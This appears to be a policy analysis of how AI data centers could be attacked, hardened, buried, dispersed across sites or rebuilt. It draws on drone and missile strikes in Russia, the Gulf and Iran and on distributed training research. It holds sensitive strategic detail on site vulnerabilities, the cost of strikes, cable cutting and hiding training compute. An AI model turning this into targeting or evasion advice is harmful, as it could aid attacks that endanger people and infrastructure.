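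An electromagnetic pulse could damage even data centers that China had not found. Delaney thinks that the United States probably couldn't intercept every warhead if China launched several, and that the damage could set American AI back by years. But the pulse would also wreck electronics in homes, hospitals and military bases, and the United States would almost certainly treat it as a nuclear attack on the whole country. China could then expect a nuclear response, which would threaten the survival that the attack was meant to ensure.

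Some of these restraints could weaken. Delaney argues that China could escalate gradually, which would show Americans its limits and leave time to negotiate. Gradual escalation would also give the United States time to defend or disperse its chips before any missiles arrived. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. Barnett and Scher similarly note that most past sabotage took place in wartime, as did all the attacks on data centers in 2026.

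Delaney estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, there would be about a 60 percent chance of Chinese attacks that delay American development by at least six months. This is one analyst's judgment, and it covers attacks of every kind, so it doesn't show how likely missile strikes in particular are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if it rested on the threat of missiles alone.

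### Sites in third countries

AI sites abroad lack much of the protection that sites in the United States and China have. The United Arab Emirates is about 2,600 kilometers from western China, and southern Malaysia is even closer to China's southern coast. Iran, a far weaker military power than the United States or China, damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026. About a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute, and Iran declared 18 large technology companies military targets.

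Such attacks also carry less risk for the attacker. Hitting an American company's building in the Gulf is serious, but it is not an attack on American soil, and nobody would mistake a drone heading for Dubai for a nuclear strike on the United States. Iran was already at war with the United States when it attacked, so its attack doesn't show how Washington would respond to a similar strike in peacetime. The attacker would also make an enemy of the host country.

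Brookings points out that a host government cannot guarantee the United States that AI data centers on its territory will be safe. If large training clusters moved abroad, the United States might have to commit forces to defend them, much as its dependence on Taiwan's fabs gives it a stake in defending the island. The Gulf sites hold a small part of American compute today, so losing them would not cripple American AI development, but the loss would matter more if developers put their largest clusters there.

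A state may not need force to deprive its rival of compute in a third country. In a Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars of the Naval War College find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think it could press the government to deny American firms access to data centers there. Bombing the data centers could also cut off Chinese companies that rent chips there. The United States could similarly try to stop Chinese customers from renting American chips abroad through export rules and pressure on cloud companies.

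China might want to capture data centers in Taiwan intact. Vogt and Kollars note that companies are building new ones in the south, far from the northern ports and the capital that most invasion scenarios focus on. An invader that seized them would gain any chips the defenders had not removed or destroyed.

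## How much would hardening and underground siting protect?

Nets, stronger walls and local air defense could probably protect an AI site from a few small drones at little extra cost. They would not stop an attacker with large missiles. Deep burial might, but a buried site on the scale of today's largest clusters would take years to build, would be hard to enlarge and would still depend on equipment at the surface. The American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 also suggest that bombs can disable a site inside a mountain, although nobody outside Iran knows exactly what survived.

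### Screens, nets and spacing

Most security standards for data centers focus on keeping intruders out of the building, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker. Defending against air attack requires different measures, and the cheapest first step is to cover whatever is most exposed. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and netting that makes a site harder to observe from above. Russian operators began installing anti-drone nets after the October 2026 attacks, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*.

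A net can catch a small drone or set off its warhead away from the wall, but it does nothing against a ballistic missile. Roman Chustuzian, a director at the Russian investment firm KAMA FLOW, estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site, while a successful strike can cause a loss of 87 percent of the site's value and months of downtime (TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026)). On those figures, protection pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a loss by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points over the life of the site. A Russian operator in late 2026 could easily expect a reduction that large, but an operator in Ohio probably couldn't, which may be why American companies don't build this way.

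Putting more space between buildings limits how far a fire can spread and how much a single warhead can destroy. It hardly slows the computing, since light takes about five microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber. The main expense is land. A 50-megawatt data center in Russia already needs 12 to 14 hectares, according to ServerNews' *NF Group*, and wide gaps would add to that. Separation helps only if each building has its own power and cooling, because otherwise the loss of one shared plant stops them all. The Council on Foreign Relations lists such integration, along with size and fixed location, among the reasons data centers are vulnerable. A developer can plan wide spacing into a new campus with little delay, but can't add it to halls that already stand side by side.

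### Reinforced construction

Thicker walls and roofs protect against blast and flying fragments, such as those from the near miss that disabled an Amazon site in Bahrain. They are also fairly cheap. ServerNews reports that building work makes up about 15 percent of the cost of a Russian data center, so if reinforcement doubled the cost of that work, the whole data center would cost about 15 percent more.

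Hardening adds a smaller share to the cost of an AI site because the chips are so expensive. Suppose everything except the computing hardware accounts for a third of the $39.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's largest site. Doubling the cost of the building work would then add about $2 billion, or 5 percent of the total.

Concrete can't protect all of the cooling equipment, because some of it has to stay in the open to release heat into the air or a body of water. If an attack wrecked the cooling but spared the halls, the chips would survive and the site would stand idle until somebody replaced the equipment. That would be much better for the owner than a fire among the servers.

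Reinforced walls can protect a data center hall from a drone with a small warhead, but a heavy missile would go through any roof that a company could practically build over a hall of that size. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles.

### Air defense around a single site

Owners can buy radars, cameras and radio sensors that detect approaching drones, but stopping the drones is harder. Aviation law usually forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, and jamming the controls of some newer drones has no effect because they don't send or receive radio signals. In practice, the state has to provide the air defense or at least license it.

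A Patriot battery, the main American system against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, costs roughly $1 billion with its interceptors, less than 3 percent of the cost of Amazon's largest site. The main constraint is supply, because manufacturers take years to fill orders and armies want the same batteries for their own bases. Half of American compute may be spread across 18 to 70 sites, and the US Army could hardly spare 70 batteries.

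About one in ten of Ukraine's FP-1 drones gets past Russia's defenses and reaches its target, so each hit costs Ukraine around $550,000. If a site's own defenses cut that rate to one in 50, a hit would cost $2.75 million, still far less than the site is worth. Air defense therefore works better against an attacker with few weapons than against a neighbor that can send cheap drones every night.

### What governments have done since the attacks

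Russia has gone furthest in forcing owners to act. On August 24, 2026, before Ukraine had struck any of the large Russian data centers, President Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of important facilities if their owners protect them badly or repair damage too slowly. The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026) reports that the decree covers communications facilities as well as energy and transport, sets no time limit, and leaves the list of covered facilities open-ended.

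The decree's rule about repairs may have been its main point. Abbas Gallyamov, a political analyst and former speechwriter for Putin, thinks the decree was aimed at refinery owners who no longer want to pay for repairs because they expect to be hit again, according to ABC News' *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026). A private AI developer that had lost a $30 billion site might also hesitate to rebuild in the same place, even if it had the money, so the speed of recovery would depend partly on whether the government paid for rebuilding or ordered it.

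In October, after the attacks on Yandex, Sberbank and VK, Russia's digital ministry issued guidelines that sort data centers into three tiers. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* describes the top tier as sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more. The ministry wants new top-tier sites built underground or in bunkers. It wants existing sites reinforced, made harder to see from the air and equipped with anti-drone systems. Industry participants told Kommersant that the measures would raise the price of data center services by about 10 percent and that additional facilities could take 6 to 12 months to build.

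Russia is also using spare capacity to gain time. A decree of November 2 gave private data centers ten days to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for the state, which can demand it within a day, and allowed the temporary use of data centers abroad. An industry representative told Kommersant that this would cost operators little because about 30 percent of commercial capacity stands idle as a reserve. AI developers do not keep a comparable reserve.

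Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country is moving digital infrastructure underground, according to The Free Press Journal. UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged* reports that the government keeps copies of its data in underground data centers and with cloud providers abroad. Many data centers in Kyiv have stopped working after Russian strikes, but online government services have continued. This is good evidence that burial and copying can protect databases, which need little power, but much weaker evidence about training clusters.

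The United Arab Emirates is the only country known to be redesigning a frontier-scale AI site because of Iranian attacks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the planned five-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of sites around the country. Some may be underground, and facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains. The plans include interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase, a $30 billion one-gigawatt cluster, will go ahead with some modifications. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says the project is progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect its cost or schedule.

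Neither the United States nor China has announced a comparable program. Two US Naval War College analysts, writing for the Modern War Institute, say defense planners will have to consider how to protect a few dozen huge campuses, but they don't mention any measure already under way. Both countries can place AI sites far from their borders, and for now that distance seems to provide most of the sites' protection.

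### Data centers already underground

Companies have put data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. The best-known is probably Pionen in Sweden, which has operated for more than 15 years in a former nuclear shelter 30 meters underground. Its capacity is a little over one megawatt, according to Kommersant. Colossus 2 has more than 1,000 times as much.

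New projects are small too. Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecom, is negotiating with the mining company Norilsk Nickel over an underground data center. One expert told CNews that Russia might have five to ten buried sites by 2031, of 5 to 10 megawatts each. Together they would have at most 100 megawatts.

At this scale burial is affordable. A consultant at iKS-Consulting estimates that an underground site costs 30 to 40 percent more than a comparable one above ground. The extra money pays for rock supports, waterproofing, mine ventilation, lifts, escape routes and cables from the surface, though the builder may save some money on cooling. The site also needs stable rock, enough electricity and fast network connections. Norilsk Nickel has its own power stations and gas fields, but it operates above the Arctic Circle, where there are no main fiber lines and few engineers want to work.

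If everything except the computing hardware in a gigawatt site costs a third of $39.3 billion, the Russian estimate of a 40 percent premium would add only about $5 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the whole project to cost several hundred billion dollars and construction to take three to five times as long as usual, but they don't show how they reached those figures. The Russian estimate comes from people who price such projects, but it covers sites a hundred times smaller, and the hardest problems of burial grow with size.

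### Heat, air and power

The computing hardware itself would fit underground fairly easily. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of hardware needs at most 10,000 racks. With aisles, these might take up 30,000 to 50,000 square meters, or about four to seven soccer fields. Mines often have more floor space than that.

Removing the heat is much harder. A one-gigawatt site releases 86.4 trillion joules a day, and evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. Cooling the site by evaporation alone would therefore turn about 36,000 tonnes of water into vapor every day, enough to fill 14 Olympic swimming pools.

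If each cubic meter of air leaving the mine carried away 20 grams of that vapor, the ventilation would have to move about 21,000 cubic meters of air per second, far more than even a very large mine needs. The practical alternative is to pump warm water up to cooling towers and send it back down cold. If the water warmed by 10°C in the halls, the pumps would have to move about 24 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic pool in under two minutes. Cooling towers that can handle that flow are large and visible.

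A military command bunker can shut its doors and run on stored supplies for a while because it produces so little heat, but a gigawatt cluster produces too much to do this. Storing one day of its heat in an underground reservoir would take almost 700,000 cubic meters of water, warmed by 30°C. Rock absorbs heat too slowly to help much. One Russian executive told Kommersant that a buried data center turns into something like a bathhouse, even though the surrounding ground is cooler than the air above.

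Underground sites beside cold water can do without cooling towers. A data center in a former mine on the Norwegian coast, for example, uses water from a fjord for cooling. A large buried cluster could do the same if there were suitable rock next to a deep lake or the sea, though few such places also have a gigawatt of spare electricity.

The power supply has a similar problem. The site must either bring in electricity from the surface by cable or generate it underground, which requires bringing in fuel and air and removing exhaust and more heat. The head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS told Kommersant that all the connections to an underground structure usually run through one shaft, so a single accident can cut them all. Builders can add shafts, but each one costs money and gives the site another opening.

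Burial thus protects the chips, the most expensive part of a data center, but not the surface power and cooling equipment they need. After a strike on that equipment, the developer wouldn't have to buy a million new chips, but it would have to replace transformers, pumps and cooling towers, which takes weeks or months if it has spares and years if it doesn't.

### Time and room to grow

The delay in building may matter more than the cost. Even the fastest large data centers above ground take a year or more to build, so taking three to five times as long underground would mean at least three to five years. If the size of the largest cluster doubled every year, which is slower than its recent pace, a buried site designed to match today's largest would be an eighth of the largest cluster's size if it opened in three years and a thirty-second if it opened in five.

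Hendrycks and colleagues add that a developer who later wanted ten times as many chips would find it prohibitively difficult to enlarge a buried site. This is right about power and heat, because the shafts, pipes and cables limit both. But over several years, the owner could multiply the site's compute without more digging by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Oracle's site for OpenAI already has about 57 percent more compute per megawatt of IT power than Amazon's largest site.

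Burial does nothing to keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Construction also gives a rival years to react. The rival could sabotage the project before it was finished, or threaten something unrelated to AI until the builder gave up. A state could shorten the wait by using an existing mine, but experts who spoke to Kommersant estimated that a Russian pilot project would still need at least a year.

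Burying a reserve is more realistic than burying a whole frontier effort. Weights, code and data fit into a site the size of Pionen. A 100-megawatt cluster would hold roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents if it were as efficient as Colossus 2, and would produce a tenth as much heat as a gigawatt site. After an attack on everything above ground, it could keep experiments going, though it couldn't train a frontier model at close to normal speed.

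### The test at Iran's enrichment sites

On June 22, 2025, American bombers and cruise missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites: Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Fordo, where Iran enriched uranium, lies deep inside a mountain, and Natanz has large underground halls. The strikes on these two sites are the closest precedents for an attack on a buried AI site, because both held rows of delicate, expensive machines that Iran wanted to protect.

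Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told CNN that the underground halls at Natanz were badly affected when earlier Israeli attacks cut off the electricity, while Fordo had its own emergency power and avoided that problem (Avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju*). Centrifuges spin so fast that a sudden loss of power can wreck them, but a blackout would do much less damage to AI chips.

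Estimates of the damage at the three sites varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | Damage | Delay to the nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| American officials | Extremely severe at all three sites | About two years |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Sites damaged but not destroyed | A few months |
| Israeli intelligence | Sites damaged, program not destroyed | |
| IAEA | Enormous | |
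| Iran | Superficial at first, later "significant and serious" | |

The depth of the sites made the damage hard to assess. Satellite images showed craters at Fordo, but Grossi told the IAEA's board that nobody, including the agency, could yet fully assess the damage below ground, according to The Media Line's *IAEA Says Iran’s Fordo Site Likely Suffered Major Damage* (2025). Inspectors have still not returned. In November 2026 the IAEA didn't know the condition or even the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the Israeli bombing began (Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). Diplomats suspect it is in the tunnels at Isfahan.

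But the delay has lasted longer than the lowest estimate. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Earlier that year, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran was not trying to rebuild it.

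This doesn't prove that the two-year estimate was right. The leaked report estimated how soon Iran could recover, and Iran seems not to have tried. It had good reason to wait, because its enemies could see repair work from above and were willing to strike again. They did so in 2026, and satellite images showed new damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz (JNS's *IAEA detects fresh damage to Iran’s Natanz nuclear facility*). So the 16 months without visible repairs reflect the threat of another attack as well as the damage from the first.

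Part of Iran's nuclear program may have survived the strikes. Iran previously had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and what happened to it is still uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That amount of uranium is easy to move and hide. A model's weights are even easier, so an attack on a buried AI site would probably leave its owner with the finished model but no large cluster to improve it.

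The worst problem burial creates for an attacker may be uncertainty about whether a strike worked. A state that bombed an underground cluster because it feared the model being trained there would want to know within days whether training had stopped. Cooling towers that no longer gave off heat would suggest it had, but they wouldn't show whether the chips were intact or how soon the owner could restart them. A frightened attacker might keep bombing or demand inspections, as the United States and Israel have with Iran.

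### Whom burial would protect

The strikes on Iran's buried sites were possible because the United States has bombs made to penetrate deep rock and stealth bombers that can carry them. No other country is known to have both. So a deeply buried American cluster would be much safer from Chinese conventional weapons than a Chinese one would be from American conventional weapons, although China's air defenses are far stronger than Iran's were.

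The United States would get the best protection from building underground but has the least reason to do it. American developers are growing quickly and would lose the most by fixing the size of a site years ahead. Distance also helps protect them. China has less compute and adds it more slowly, so it would give up less by building underground, and it has more to fear from American bombers.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify large AI data centers, because even a rumor of a protected project could frighten a rival into acting early. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They also want the sites to be far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

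Such an agreement would be harder to reach now than when they wrote in March 2025. Since then, wars that had little to do with AI have damaged data centers in four countries, and the operators want protection from drones whatever the US and Chinese governments think about superintelligence. A workable rule might forbid only deep burial of the biggest clusters and allow nets, stronger walls and drone defenses, which would hardly hinder a great power with large missiles. Outsiders can usually see excavation on the scale that deep burial requires, but they may not be able to tell what it is for until the chips arrive.

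## Can frontier training be spread over many sites?

Developers can probably spread frontier training over a dozen or more large sites at little extra cost if they connect the sites with dedicated fiber. Training a frontier model over ordinary internet links may also be possible, but the largest such runs have used about a thousandth of the compute of a leading 2025 model. Dispersal lets a project continue after losing some of its chips, whereas burial protects the chips from bombs. But a dispersed project has more sites to defend and depends on cables that an attacker could cut.

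### Why training has been concentrated

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory, so developers divide it among many chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout each training step. Developers also run many copies of the model at once, each on different text. In each step, every copy produces a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for each of the model's weights. The copies then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so they start the next step with identical weights.

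In this arrangement, one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists the conditions under which the arrangement works: a fast network whose layout doesn't change, identical chips, and hardware that fails only occasionally. Developers can meet these conditions most easily at a single site.

Light takes about five milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometers of fiber, and an H100 can do about ten trillion calculations in that time. If developers divided one copy of a model between distant buildings in the usual way, its chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Averaging gradients between full copies of the model happens only once per step, so it tolerates delay better, but it requires sending an enormous amount of data. As Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains, congestion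 and lost data slow the exchange further, so a fast link alone doesn't make two clusters perform like one.

### Linking large campuses

One way to spread training over many sites is to connect them with links fast enough to exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a ten-gigawatt run at 23 American sites of 300 to 800 megawatts, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each step would take about five seconds. Exchanging the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public, would take about 0.2 seconds if each link carried 30 times as much data as a modern transatlantic cable. The exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

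This is only a calculation, but smaller tests support it. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at more than 96 percent of its single-site speed. The run used only about 3,000 chips, so it provides little evidence about the problems of synchronizing a million.

Large developers are already linking data centers to train models. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring buildings. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has connected AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometers apart, to run as one system. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at any one site, and that the company added more than 190,000 kilometers of fiber in the United States in a year. Smaller customers can now rent something similar. Lagonsin's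 *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart. Companies are linking sites mainly because electricity is easier to find in several places than in one, but the same links would help them survive an attack.

### Exchanging updates less often

Sites that lack such a network can exchange updates less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

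1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. The site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 100, so its copy gradually drifts away from the others.
3. The site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference sums up everything it learned in those steps.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They treat the average as one large correction to the shared model, then start again from the corrected weights.

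Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups of chips trained a model as well as ordinary training did while communicating 500 times less. Later versions of the method further reduce the data sent between sites by storing each number in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and keeping the rest for a later exchange.

Suppose several sites train a model with a trillion parameters and complete a step every five seconds. An update has one number per parameter, so at four bytes each, a full update is four terabytes. The link speeds below assume that data flows continuously while the chips compute.

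| What each site sends | Data sent in 100 steps | Link speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| A full update after every step | 400 terabytes | 6,400 gigabits per second |
| A full update every 100 steps | 4 terabytes | 64 gigabits per second |
| The same, with one byte per number | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabits per second |
| The same, compressed 146 times | 27 gigabytes | 0.4 gigabits per second |

Sharing updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent by a factor of 100, and heavy compression cuts it by another factor of 146. The setup in the last row needs no more than a fast office internet connection. The compression figure comes from a real training run, Covenant-72B, but that run shared updates every 30 steps, which would raise the bandwidth in the last row to about 1.5 gigabits per second.

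The sites in the original method still had to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a version that removes this requirement. A central program collects the updates that have arrived, allows a short grace period for late ones, and moves on. A site that drops out can rejoin later. In simulation, the link speed needed across eight data centers fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of two to five gigabits per second.

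### What it costs in quality

Published results differ somewhat on how much quality is lost. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. By extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute to match a single site. Google's results look better. Models trained with the decoupled method on eight groups of chips averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training.

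*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that its method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow, so the gap may narrow with size. But its comparisons stopped at nine billion parameters, and a benchmark average could hide a small loss. A frontier run over eight sites would probably need somewhat more compute than a run at one site, up to about 50 percent more. That would matter a great deal in a close commercial race, but much less to a state whose largest cluster had been destroyed.

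### How far it has gone over the internet

Several small groups have trained large models with participants scattered across the internet.

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Chips busy 82 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 B200s | Chips busy 94.5 percent of the time |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 48 A100s | About 65 percent of the speed of one site |

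The best evidence comes from the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, alternated between training alone for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. At least 70 took part over the whole run, joining and leaving freely. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, though it did worse on several other tests. *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares it to a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

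Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B but less convincing as evidence. Its figures come from a promotional article, TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*. The run's 48 chips have only a few percent of the computing power of those used for Covenant-72B, so the run is better evidence that the method can handle a model of that size than that the method can produce a good one.

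Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

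Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will train frontier models, because it thinks gathering enough chips from volunteers is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. A government could avoid that problem by ordering cloud companies to pool chips they already had in a few dozen well-connected data centers. The weak record of volunteer networks therefore probably understates what a state could do after an attack.

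### Work that spreads easily

Developers have never needed a giant cluster to serve customers or run most experiments. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder to spread over many sites, but the final training run uses a fairly small share of a developer's R&D compute.

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason, falls in between. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and each attempt is independent of the others. The computers generating them can also use a copy of the model that is a few training steps out of date, so a slow link between sites does little harm.

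Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach in a later run, INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 scattered machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute in total as the machines that adjusted the weights. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a developer using a million chips for reinforcement learning would need only about 200,000 of them in one tightly linked cluster. The ratio may not hold, since INTELLECT-2 was a small model, and Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a single site.

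The more of their compute developers devote to work that can be spread over many sites, the less of their effort an attacker can stop by destroying one giant cluster. The cluster that adjusts the weights would still be a valuable target, but it would be smaller and easier to replace. The shift toward such work could reverse. Epoch AI warns that a new technique might need heavy communication between chips, and then only developers with large single clusters could use it.

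### What dispersal would change for an attacker

If an attacker destroyed one of eight equal sites, the run could continue with seven-eighths of its compute, and the remaining work would take about 14 percent longer. With 23 equal sites, the attacker would have to destroy 12 to halve the speed. Each site holds a full copy of the model, so the developer would lose very little training progress.

Google tested something close to this by deliberately removing hardware during training. Training continued after whole groups of chips were lost, and the chips rejoined when they became available again. In one simulation, 1.2 million chips each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds overall. Training in eight separate groups made productive use of 88 percent of the chips' time, against 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Random failures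 are only a rough guide to an attack, which could remove several whole sites on the same day and keep them out of action.

The links between sites are easier to damage than the sites. Nobody can guard thousands of kilometers of cable, and cutting one kills no one and is hard to trace, so a state might try it long before it considered missiles. But crews can usually repair a land cable within hours or days, and a developer that had prepared could switch to infrequent exchanges over ordinary commercial lines. As with cyberattacks, an attacker would have to keep cutting cables to keep disrupting training.

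Dispersal has other drawbacks. Air defense for 23 sites would take 23 scarce Patriot batteries instead of one. Keeping copies of the weights in more buildings gives spies more chances to steal them. Builders need permits in several states and skilled workers at each site, and engineers have to manage a more complicated run. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites as large as they can power, and to spread one run over several only when they want around ten gigawatts. Even then, it expects each site to draw hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts, and satellites can easily find sites that large.

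A state that cared more about survival than cost could use much smaller sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can regulate large training clusters partly because they are easy to detect. Eight sites, each small enough to pass for an ordinary data center, could together hold 100,000 H100s. At the 30 percent efficiency that Epoch AI assumes, they could match the computing behind Grok 4 in a little over three months, or almost five if the run needed 1.5 times as much compute. Nobody has shown that training with infrequent exchanges between sites works at this scale, and the resulting model would be well behind the frontier by late 2026. But the amount of computing a state can hide no longer depends only on the largest building it can conceal.

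China may have the most to gain from these methods, because its compute seems to be scattered over many modest sites and to include both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Google showed that two generations of its own chips, one about 18 percent slower than the other, could train one model together with no clear loss of quality. Combining chips from different manufacturers would be harder, since they need different software and can differ much more in speed.

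## How quickly could a state rebuild its compute?

A state that lost most of its compute could probably return to its former level in less than a year, provided new chips kept arriving and it had buildings and power ready for them. If chip deliveries also stopped, each month without them would set it back another month. The United States buys most of the world's new AI chips, so it could rebuild quickly as long as the fabs in Taiwan kept running. China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States buys and can't freely buy more, and Russia makes hardly any.

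### Using what survives

Recovery is fastest if the chips survive. If the attack damaged only the power or cooling, the site can restart after repairs, which take weeks to years depending on spare parts. If it destroyed the chips but left a usable hall, the owner can install new ones there. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

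Owners can also move surviving chips, as Yandex says it did with its supercomputers. The chips need a data hall elsewhere with enough power and cooling, and few owners keep one empty. The most likely places are new buildings whose own chips haven't arrived. Moving chips therefore helps most when chip deliveries have stopped, because those buildings would otherwise stand idle.

A government's largest reserve is the compute it could take from other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were in operation worldwide. If 72 percent of those were in the United States, the country had about 11.5 million. Even if an attack had destroyed 85 percent of them, the government could have restored OpenAI's compute to its previous level by giving it everything that survived.

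In practice OpenAI could not have used all the surviving compute. Some of the chips would be at sites too small or too badly connected for a large training run. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, much of it in chips of its own design, which need different software from Nvidia's. Anthropic would adapt more easily because it already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

One developer has already taken over a rival's compute by contract. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Press reports said Anthropic's compute spending would rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. If a company can add that much compute in a few months by negotiation, a government with emergency powers could probably do it at least as fast.

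The harm to the public would depend on whose chips the government took. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, which the country could do without for a while. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud division, and losing that would hurt many other businesses.

The pool of compute that a government could reassign to its leading AI developers after an attack may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers started with a 20 percent share and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. The government would then have little other compute to give them.

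A state could also rent compute abroad. On the published national shares, countries other than the United States and China have 10 to 18 percent of the world's AI compute, or 13 to 25 percent of the American stock. If the United States lost nine-tenths of its own compute, renting all of this would give it a total of two to three and a half times what remained at home. American companies already own some of these chips, but their other customers would have to give up access.

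### How long a large data center takes to build

The fastest published build time for a large AI data center is 122 days, for xAI's first Colossus in 2024. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, quotes the figure from xAI's own website. Others had told xAI to expect 24 months. The company saved time by using a former appliance factory instead of constructing a new building. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 five and a half months later.

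Gigawatt sites take longer to build. In November 2025 Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, counting projected dates. The 1-year figure was xAI's own forecast for Colossus 2, which the company probably missed. Epoch AI's first entry for the site is from February 2025, and more than 13 months later the site had about 560,000 H100-equivalents, probably too few to use a gigawatt.

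Much of the time needed to rebuild is spent after the roof is finished. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after that point, because the owner still has to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it assumes a later date.

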